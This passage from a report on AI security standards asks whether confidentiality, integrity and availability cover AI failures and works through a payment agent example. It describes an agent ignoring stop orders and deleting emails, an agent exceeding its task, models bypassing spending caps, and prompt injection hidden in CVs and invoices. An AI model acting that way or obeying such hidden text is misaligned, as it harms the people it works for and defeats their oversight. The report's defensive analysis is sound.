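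Their example is an attack that makes an AI spam filter block legitimate messages. The filter still runs normally, but its answers are so bad that people cannot use it as intended. The difference between an integrity attack and an availability attack then becomes a matter of how many errors the attack causes. Nobody has set the threshold, such as how many tumours a hospital's model must miss before an integrity attack on it counts as an availability attack.

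*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* accepts this change and defines "cognitive availability" as keeping the quality of reasoning above a usable threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how quality can fall without an attacker. An overloaded AI service may quietly pass its customers' requests to a smaller model instead of failing, and then "an availability incident looks like a quality incident". A customer whose contract promises only uptime has no claim, even though the answers are worse. The paper suggests that the contract name the smallest acceptable model.

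Integrity is harder to apply. If it means the accuracy of a model's answers as well as of stored data, then every wrong answer is a security failure. A hospital whose model reads 2,000 scans a week and gets 3% wrong would log 60 incidents a week without any attack, which would make a real attack hard to find.

A defender of the triad could apply accuracy only to stored records, not to a model's answers. That would shorten the log, but it would also exclude attacks that change only the answer and leave every record intact. Bieringer and colleagues instead count an event as an AI security incident only if it affects one of the three properties and also leads to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights. They also ask reporters to record the attacker's intent.

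Villa and colleagues have a more elegant solution, which is to subtract the ordinary mistakes. They describe security as a game. The attacker has certain powers, such as seeing the model, adding training data or planting text that the model will read. The attacker chooses a prompt, the model answers, and a rule that they call φ determines whether the answer is acceptable, given the prompt and its context. If *p* is the probability of an acceptable answer when nobody is attacking, then

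attacker's advantage = Pr[unacceptable answer under attack] − (1 − *p*)

The hospital's model has *p* = 0.97. If an attacker can make it fail on 45% of scans, the advantage is 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42. The 60 ordinary mistakes a week no longer count as security failures, but the attack still does. A model is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can raise the advantage above a small limit.

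This answers the objection about wrong answers, but it excludes failures without an attacker, which give nobody an advantage however much harm they do. Villa and colleagues treat such failures as safety problems, so a committee that adopted their approach would need to deal with them elsewhere.

### Eight examples under three definitions of integrity

Most disagreements about the triad are about integrity, so it helps to test several definitions on the same examples. The U.S. Code defines integrity in terms of improper modification or destruction. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a similar definition, under which AI systems should be free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their behavior. ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which the table applies to a model's answers as well as to data. Qi and colleagues use a broader definition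 from NIST, which covers data and also requires that a system "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner, free from unauthorized manipulation".

The table shows whether the triad as a whole covers each example under each definition. The verdicts are this report's own.

| Example | Integrity as no improper change | Integrity as accuracy and completeness | Integrity as intended function |
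|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | yes, confidentiality | yes, confidentiality | yes, confidentiality |
| Someone infers whose records were in the training data | yes, confidentiality | yes, confidentiality | yes, confidentiality |
| A model misclassifies an input that an attacker crafted | no | yes, integrity | yes, integrity |
| A model obeys instructions hidden in a document | only if data leaks, changes or becomes unavailable | also if the model's answer is false | yes |
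| Queries drain a system's energy and computing time | yes, availability, if the service suffers | yes, availability, if the service suffers | yes, availability, if the service suffers |
| A user gets a chatbot to help with a fraud | no | no, if the answer is correct | yes, if the user got around a safeguard |
| An agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved | only if it leaks or improperly changes data, or makes something unavailable | only if data leaks, becomes false or becomes unavailable | disputed |
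| An untampered model gives biased output | no | yes, if the output is wrong | disputed |

Stolen weights and inferred records are losses of confidentiality in the ordinary sense. Queries that drain a provider's computing resources are losses of availability, unless the provider automatically rents more computers when demand rises. In that case customers notice nothing and the provider gets a very large bill, which is a financial loss but not a loss of availability as ISO defines it.

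Suppose a fraudster designs an image of an invoice so that a retailer's fraud filter will label it genuine. The fraudster made the file, and nobody has altered anything of the retailer's, so a definition of integrity based on improper change doesn't cover the attack. That gap is acceptable for Banerjee and Aarne, who are concerned with backdoors and other tampering. It would be strange in a general standard, because crafting inputs to fool a model is one of the most studied attacks on AI.

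Researchers who accept the triad disagree about where prompt injection through hidden instructions belongs in it. Villa and colleagues list prompt injection under confidentiality. Qi and colleagues discuss it mainly under integrity and mention that it can also damage availability. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) collects exploits against real products to show that prompt injection can undermine all three.

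They can all be right, because the damage depends on the instructions. The case is harder when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the employer's AI system to recommend them. No secret gets out, no record changes and the system keeps running. If the applicant is good, the recommendation may even be correct. But the employer has still lost the chance to get a recommendation that the applicant didn't write, and only the definition based on intended function covers this loss.

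**Misuse.** Qi and colleagues make a good argument for treating a bypassed safeguard as a loss of integrity. They say the safeguard is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the dangerous advice people extract from chatbots is too naive to matter, as critics of research on such attacks sometimes claim. Researchers who study the problem now will also be better prepared when models can give advice that does matter.

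The argument that confidentiality, integrity and availability can cover the AI cases works only if a safeguard breaks. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company KDDI Research, sets out how failures of AI systems lead to harm for people and society. It finds that misuse can cause harm even when a system has every quality it should have, because criminals take advantage of its accuracy and availability. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite letter about an unpaid invoice, which thousands of honest businesses also ask for. The chatbot has no reason to refuse, and nothing in it has failed. No definition of integrity covers that case, and adding a fourth security property wouldn't help.

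If the retailer's agent has permission to send email, it breaks no access rule when it exceeds its task and emails a supplier to cancel a contract. *SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes the gap that can arise between what an agent is allowed to do and what it should do. Security engineers have often assumed that anyone with permission to do something would behave predictably.

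The agent did not perform its intended function, but it was not manipulated without authorisation either, so whether this is a loss of integrity depends on which half of NIST's wording one stresses. Baek and colleagues' version of integrity is easier to apply here, because one of their four kinds requires an agent's actions to comply with its authority and with security policy, and doesn't mention an attacker. A committee could therefore cover this case under integrity if it wrote a new definition.

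A model trained on an employer's past hiring decisions may give women lower scores because the employer used to hire few of them. Kato and colleagues list biased output as a result of lost integrity, with bias in the training data as the cause. Qi and colleagues treat fairness as a related discipline outside both safety and security, though they note that an attacker can introduce bias on purpose.

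The definitions don't settle the matter. A model that underestimates women is inaccurate if it is supposed to predict who will do the job well, but it may be quite accurate, and just as unfair, if it is supposed to predict whom the employer would have hired. Intended function doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on whose intentions count. Villa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that if developers train a model to give biased or incorrect information, the output is in line with the developers' objectives.

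None of the three definitions therefore covers all eight examples without dispute. Integrity could cover all of them except misuse that bypasses nothing, but only if it meant something like "the system does what it ought to do". That meaning is as loose as the vehicle standard's use of the word and would hide gaps in the same way.

### Classifying, protecting and testing

People who argue about the triad often have different uses for it in mind, and it works much better for some uses than for others.

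The triad works well for classifying a case after the event. An incident team can put most of the eight examples under one of its three headings if it consistently uses a broad definition of integrity. That is good enough for counting incidents and comparing years, but it is less informative than it looks because so many cases end up under integrity. Kato and colleagues set six other qualities beside the triad: explainability, fairness of output, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. They found that a loss of integrity can damage all six. This could be evidence that integrity is fundamental, or a sign that a reader can learn very little about what went wrong from the label "loss of integrity".

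Confidentiality and availability are a reasonable start for choosing controls. Someone who wants to keep weights secret will think of access restrictions and encryption, and someone worried about queries that drain computing resources will limit how much each user can consume. Integrity is a good guide when defined narrowly. Banerjee and Aarne's four approaches follow quite naturally from their definition: securing development computers, auditing the training data, examining the finished model for hidden behaviour, and monitoring it in use.

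A broad definition removes that connection. Checking files for tampering doesn't stop a crafted invoice. Training a model on crafted inputs helps with the invoice but won't keep an agent within its task. In Kato and colleagues' map, the defences listed under integrity depend on the particular attack, such as detecting poisoned data or checking prompts. Supporters of the triad can fairly reply that standards already list threats, so the property doesn't have to identify the defences by itself. But a list of attacks doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker, such as those of the agent and the biased model.

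Even a control that fits the problem may cover only part of it. Villa and colleagues review Progent, a tool that restricts an agent to the actions it needs for a task. Progent could stop the retailer's agent from emailing suppliers if the retailer had foreseen this and forbidden it. It wouldn't stop the hidden line in the CV, because it restricts the agent's actions but not what the model writes. Baek and colleagues add that a series of permitted steps can produce a result that nobody authorised.

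The triad is weakest as a basis for testing. A tester needs to know which property should hold, against what kind of attacker, and how often it may fail. Availability comes closest, since "accessible and usable on demand" suggests measuring response times while someone sends queries meant to exhaust the system's resources. Confidentiality also needs a limit. Villa and colleagues argue that a model could not learn to tell cats from dogs if it completely hid whether any given example was in its training data, so a specification has to say which data needs protecting and how well.

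To test integrity, the tester would need something like the rule φ, which Villa and colleagues call "not implementable". Nobody can write a program that recognises every correct, useful and harmless answer. The paper gives the example of a user who asks about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

Their game also doesn't count the theft of a model's weights as a loss, although this is the easiest of the eight examples for the triad to cover. They say the game unifies confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it does so by putting all three into φ, which depends only on prompts, context and answers. An attacker who can see the model but never gets a bad answer from it therefore does not win.

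Villa and colleagues suggest dividing φ into smaller rules. One model proposes an answer and another accepts or rejects it, with each model responsible for its own part of φ. The researchers prove that if both models are reliable and secure for their own parts, the combination is reliable and secure for the whole. The drawback is that the second model may have to be about as complex as the first. Although the researchers defend the triad, they recommend separate, smaller criteria when they want security that people can measure. A tester can count how often an agent leaves its task, or how often users talk a chatbot out of a refusal. But if the specification contains only "integrity: high", the tester can't know that the buyer wanted either number.

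## A procedure for choosing additional characteristics

To give testers more guidance than "integrity: high", a committee has to name additional characteristics in the specification, and it needs a way to decide which ones are worth adding. The cases suggest a six-step procedure. It is this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Step | What the committee does | Case behind it |
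|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Decides whether the list will define incidents, rate impact, organise controls or guide tests | NIST, NSA and CISA only wanted to define incidents, so they could leave the three properties alone |
| 2. Losses | Names the losses that would be unacceptable, and to whom | Car makers start from a collision, and nuclear plants from a safety function that fails |
| 3. Triad | Tries to describe each loss as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a named asset | ISO/SAE did this for a forged braking message |
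| 4. Remainder | Treats a loss that doesn't fit as a sign that a characteristic may be missing | NIST found that smart meters could trouble householders while all three properties held |
| 5. Tests | Puts each candidate through five tests | See below |
| 6. Place | Makes the candidate a separate property, a sub-property or an impact scale, or leaves it to another standard | Authenticity is separate in EU law and part of integrity in US law, safety is an impact scale for cars, and CEN-CENELEC left human oversight to other standards |

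The committee has to settle its definition of integrity before it looks at the losses, so that members can't widen or narrow it later to get the list they want.

Each of the five tests also comes from a case:

- *Distinctness.* The characteristic can fail while all the others hold. The list of 26 properties that Falade used fails this test, because two of its entries share a definition.
- *Verifiability.* A tester can check it against a pass mark. US nuclear rules bar a part from the commercial route if the buyer can't verify its critical characteristics.
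- *A responsible party.* The standard can name someone who has to maintain it, as most provisions in the UK code of practice do.
- *An effect on controls.* Somebody has to do something new because of it. Misuse led to a candidate that passes, because the usual integrity controls don't prevent it.
- *A settled definition.* Two readers understand the same thing by it. Intervenability fails until a committee chooses between halting a machine and correcting personal data.

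A candidate that fails may still be very important. Failing the distinctness test suggests that it belongs under an existing property, and failing the controls test suggests that the security standard doesn't need it. If only the definition is unsettled, the committee can write a better one.

### An agent that reads email and makes payments

In this example, the fictitious retailer that pays out about £10 million a day now lets an AI agent read the purchasing team's email, order goods and pay for them. The list is for a specification that the agent's developer must meet and testers will check. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes the retailer's records, settings or messages.

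The ratings use the three levels of FIPS 199, but the limits are invented. A loss is low if it costs less than £10,000, high if it costs more than £1 million or seriously harms somebody, and moderate otherwise.

| Loss | Rating | What has failed? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads supplier contracts | moderate | confidentiality |
| An intruder changes suppliers' stored bank details | high | integrity |
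| The agent is out of action for a day, and late payments cost £50,000 | moderate | availability |
| The agent pays a stranger who poses as a supplier | high | authenticity? |
| Nobody can prove who authorised a disputed payment | moderate | accountability? |
| Text hidden in a genuine supplier's invoice makes the agent buy the wrong goods for months | high | robustness? |
| The agent goes on paying after an operator orders it to stop | high | controllability? |
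| The agent draws on an employee's email about an illness | moderate | privacy? |
| A supplier can't find out why the agent refused an invoice | low | explainability? |
| The agent pays small suppliers later than large ones | moderate | fairness? |

Under the rule in FIPS 200, the agent's overall level is

max(moderate, high, moderate) = high

before anyone adds a characteristic. No addition can raise it further, so an addition is only worthwhile here if it changes which controls the retailer uses or what testers check. The next table gives the verdicts for this agent.

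| Candidate | Distinct? | Verifiable? | Responsible party? | Changes controls? | Settled definition? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | yes | yes | yes | yes | if limited to origin | sub-property of integrity |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | separate property |
| Robustness | yes | against named attacks | shared | yes | not yet | separate property, once narrowed |
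| Controllability | yes | yes | yes | yes | once divided in two | separate property |
| Privacy | yes | partly | yes | hardly | no | impact scale |
| Explainability | yes | poorly | yes | no | no | another standard |
| Fairness | yes | yes | outside the security team | not security controls | no | another standard |

### Two additions compared

Accountability changes the controls. Payment companies have already worked out how, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases that AI agents make. When two ordinary programs communicate, the specification accepts standard web security as sufficient to ensure integrity. When a language model handles either side, it counts the agent itself as "a potential attacker" and requires further mechanisms that reveal tampering. For a purchase with no human present, they work roughly like this:

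1. A manager approves limits on a screen that no language model controls, for example £2,000 of packaging from four named merchants. The signed limits form a "mandate", which also contains the agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout.
3. The agent signs a second mandate, which a hash ties to that checkout.
4. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment details check the mandates in ordinary code and return signed receipts.

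If hidden text persuades the agent to spend £9,000 on gift cards, the purchase still fails the check in step 4, whatever the agent believes. Limits the agent can change give much weaker protection. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

The mandates and receipts together give what AP2 calls a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction". A retailer that specified only confidentiality, integrity and availability could encrypt its connections, restrict access and keep backups, and still lack this evidence. It would also have no reason to keep the mandates after the payments went through. Accountability requires somebody to store them for as long as anyone might dispute a payment. The AP2 specification leaves storage rules to others,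 so the committee would have to write them.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, gives a similar reason for this kind of evidence. Today's payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout. When an agent makes the purchase, the person may have consented days earlier, but banks and regulators will still ask what the person authorised and whether the agent kept to it.

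Evidence of what happened doesn't establish who should pay for the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent, and finds that regulation hasn't caught up. Accountability still passes the test of a responsible party, because a standard can specify who must keep the evidence without specifying who must refund the money.

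This agent does not need explainability as an additional critical characteristic. A supplier whose invoice the agent refuses would like a reason, and the retailer could require the agent to write one. But the accountability log must already record the invoice, the limits in force and the decision, which is enough for a clerk to investigate a complaint. The agent's own explanation would add little reliable evidence. Anthropic, for example, had to retreat from conclusions about its models' beliefs that it had drawn from what the models said. Explainability could be critical for an AI system that refuses loans, because applicants may need the real reason to challenge the decision.

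### The closer calls

**Authenticity** has two competing definitions. AP2's general introduction describes it as a merchant's assurance that an agent's request reflects what the user really wanted, without errors or hallucinations. ITU's older definition concerns only where a message came from. If the retailer's agent misreads an email and orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the order is authentic under ITU's definition but not under AP2's. ITU's definition is much easier to test, because testers can send forged requests and count how many the agent accepts.

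Authenticity is a sub-property of integrity here because forged and altered messages both lead the agent to act on false data, and because American buyers already count a forged sender as a loss of integrity. It still needs its own test, and a committee could reasonably make it a separate property, as EU law does.

**Robustness** is a distinct characteristic even with mandates in place. Hidden text might cause the agent to buy the wrong packaging for £1,900 from one of the four approved merchants. Every other check would pass because the invoice is genuine, nobody has changed a record and the purchase is within the manager's limits. ISO/IEC's definition of robustness is too broad to test, so the specification could instead specify the attack (text hidden in an email or attachment), what the attacker knows, and a limit such as five successes in 1,000 attempts by skilled testers.

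The developer and the retailer share responsibility for robustness. The developer can train the model to ignore hidden instructions, but only the retailer can decide which mailboxes the agent reads.

**Controllability** has the clearest real case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, reported trouble with an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete emails although she had told it to seek approval first and repeatedly ordered it to stop. Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of earlier messages to save space. She had to shut it down from the computer it was running on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary.

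The triad treats deleted emails as a loss of availability, and the natural control is a backup. A backup wouldn't have helped Yue stop the agent, and the retailer can't use one to recover a payment. Controllability leads to a different control, a way to halt the agent that works even if the agent ignores messages. For the retailer, this could be a switch at the bank that blocks the agent's key.

Controllability needs two tests. In one, testers count how often the agent exceeds its limits when nobody is attacking it. In the other, they measure how long an operator takes to stop the agent while an attacker tries to delay the alert.

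**Privacy** passes the distinctness test for the same reason as in the smart meter example. The agent has permission to read the employee's email, so reading it doesn't breach confidentiality. But the most useful control is to let the agent see only messages about purchases, and ETSI's baseline already requires developers to limit an AI system's permissions to what it needs. Making privacy an impact scale, as ISO/SAE does, would still help, because the retailer would have to rate the harm to its employees separately when a property fails, instead of counting only its own losses. Data protection standards can cover permitted uses of the email.

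**Fairness** can be measured by comparing how long small and large suppliers wait to be paid. It is harder to decide what result would be fair. Equal waits may not be, because a week's delay hurts a small firm more. The purchasing department has to make that decision, and security controls can't replace its judgment.

These verdicts depend on what the agent is allowed to do. If it could only draft payments for a clerk to approve, the losses from poor robustness or controllability would probably be moderate, and the retailer might do without the second test of controllability. A standard for all AI agents could therefore define the characteristics once and let each buyer rate them.

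### Who decides, and on what evidence

Each step calls for judgement, so the result depends on who takes part. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what experts consider the most worthwhile work on AI security, and writing standards was one of the options.

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 people to scoping interviews and spoke to five. The interviews led to a list of about 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, added to the list and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort involved, and researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula for comparing projects was

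cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Standards came seventh in the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities and didn't make the ten most important. They had the eighth-highest score but rose a place because Gekker and colleagues moved a higher-scoring project to the other list. An online hub for security resources came first, although its importance score was 8.75, compared with 32.5 for standards. The divisor in the formula is about 4 for the hub and 60 for standards, so standards take more effort, more people are already working on them, or both.

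These rankings are sensitive to single ratings. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one rating of 5 counts as much as ten ratings of 4. Assuming all 14 people rated standards, a single 5 in place of a 4 would have raised the average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points, and put standards among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and recruited through professional networks, and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

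Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company whose tests led to the intrusions of 2026, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular sells security testing and audits. The paper discloses that more AI security standards could expand Irregular's market, and that the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. That is a reasonable safeguard, but reviewers can't supply the views of people who weren't invited to take part.

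The section on standards raises three questions: which components must be secured, what threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection for each. None of them is about which properties to add. Gekker and colleagues suggest a table that matches components such as hardware, models and data with "security objectives". These objectives are redundancy, supervision, isolation, and a group made up of identity, permissions and attestation. They are mostly controls, as the term is used here.

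This is modest evidence against a longer list of properties, since experts who want better standards put their effort elsewhere. But the question about adequate protection is hard to answer without a longer list. Whether an agent's isolation is adequate depends on what it must prevent, such as the theft of model weights or a payment that nobody can stop. Gekker and colleagues also want standards for agents to cover task alignment and execution boundaries, which are similar to controllability.

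A committee might prefer to look for gaps in existing documents. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a line-by-line audit of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Five researchers read each document and recorded 136 security concerns.

| Framework | Concerns | Reported gap | Share rated high or extremely high, from the paper's counts |
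|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 69.23% | 63% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75% | 61% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 80% | 63% |

A committee shouldn't rely on the reported gap percentages. The paper defines the gap as the number of concerns rated high or extremely high, divided by all the concerns found. That measures how serious the concerns are, not what share of the high-risk ones a framework leaves unaddressed, which is what the gap is supposed to show. The percentages also don't match the paper's own counts, as the last column shows. Elsewhere the paper gives NIST's gap as 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

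The method has other weaknesses. Only four outside experts checked the findings, and they saw only some of them. Nobody looked for concerns the researchers had missed. The paper also defines a concern as advice that could weaken security and potentially lead to unauthorised access or exposed data. That definition mostly concerns confidentiality, so the audit was unlikely to reveal that a framework lacked controllability, for example. The paper accepts that none of the three documents was meant mainly as a security standard.

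The causes the researchers assigned are more useful. They attributed 60 of the 136 concerns to processes that a framework didn't fully define, and another 33 to ambiguous wording, such as NIST's phrase "acceptable limits", which it doesn't define. If the researchers judged this correctly, about two thirds of the problems came from unclear text. Adding characteristics would make that worse unless each came with a definition and a way to check it.

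Other bodies leave the decision to different groups. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents, and discusses drafts with anyone who joins its Slack channel. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still describes the aim as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. In payments, Google has given its agent protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard has contributed a related system for proving what a user intended. Such companies know more about disputed payments than a general security committee, but they gain if a standard requires the evidence their own systems produce.

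Whoever decides, the committee could publish one line for each candidate characteristic, listing the loss at issue, the test that determined the outcome and any member with a financial interest. Outsiders could then dispute a particular judgement instead of the whole list.

### What NIST's proof says about safeguards

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can make an AI system robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a model from doing what its operator forbids. Whether this means that no safeguard lasts, and that standards should be revised constantly, depends on what the proof establishes.

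Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a famous result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that some true mathematical statements can't be proved from a given set of rules. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. The argument concerns a "checker" *C*, which accepts a statement *T* if it can verify a proof *p* of it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement *T*, related to the prompts that a policy forbids, for which

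*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker confirms this statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The program only has to contain a fixed set of instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits (about 20 if *n* is a million). For a large enough *n*, the program would therefore be much shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for such an *n*, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

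The checker therefore can't verify how short a program could produce the prompt, which is a different question from whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, which would let nothing harmful through. The practical conclusion is still plausible for useful systems, because people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways and attackers keep finding new ones. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded, and this supports the advice better than the theorem does.

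Based on the work, NIST recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, continuously updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. It doesn't say how often to revise a standard, and we can't derive a frequency from the theorem, because it contains no measure of time. A list of characteristics is also different from a set of guardrails. If someone finds a new way to hide instructions in an invoice, the retailer needs a new filter and perhaps a new test, but the definition of robustness can stay as it is.

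A developer probably can't demonstrate that a system meets a specification that allows no successful attacks. Vassilev aims for new exploits to cost more than attackers can afford, and a committee could turn this into a pass mark by requiring that skilled testers fail to redirect a payment within a set number of hours. The committee would need to review that number regularly as attackers' tools improve.

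### Do longer lists cost too much and overlap?

People who want to keep the list short have a good case on overlap. A list of *n* characteristics contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs that might overlap or conflict. The triad has 3 pairs. Adding the three separate properties chosen for the payment agent makes 15, adding all seven candidates would make 45, and a list of 26 properties has 325. No committee is likely to examine 325 pairs properly.

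Some overlap is harmless, though. Signed mandates support authenticity and accountability and help keep the agent within its limits, so the retailer pays for one control that serves all three purposes. Overlap is harmful when two entries describe the same loss, because a company then rates and reports that loss twice. The test of distinctness is meant to remove such pairs.

The cost of an addition is harder to judge, because some of it falls on people who had no say. If the retailer's specification requires mandates, its merchants have to check them, which a small packaging firm may find expensive. Ratings help a little, since a standard can require the full tests only where a loss is rated high. A committee should also ask its members what they would give up to make room for an addition, which the UK consultation didn't do.

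A short list also has drawbacks, though they are less visible. If the standard doesn't name a characteristic, each buyer has to work out alone that an agent needs a stop mechanism independent of the agent, and some will find out only after an incident. A reasonable compromise is to make additions easier to remove. The committee could record which control each addition changed and, at the next revision, drop any that no specification, test or incident report had used. NIST's privacy objectives might fail such a review as security requirements, since FIPS 199 has never required agencies to rate them.
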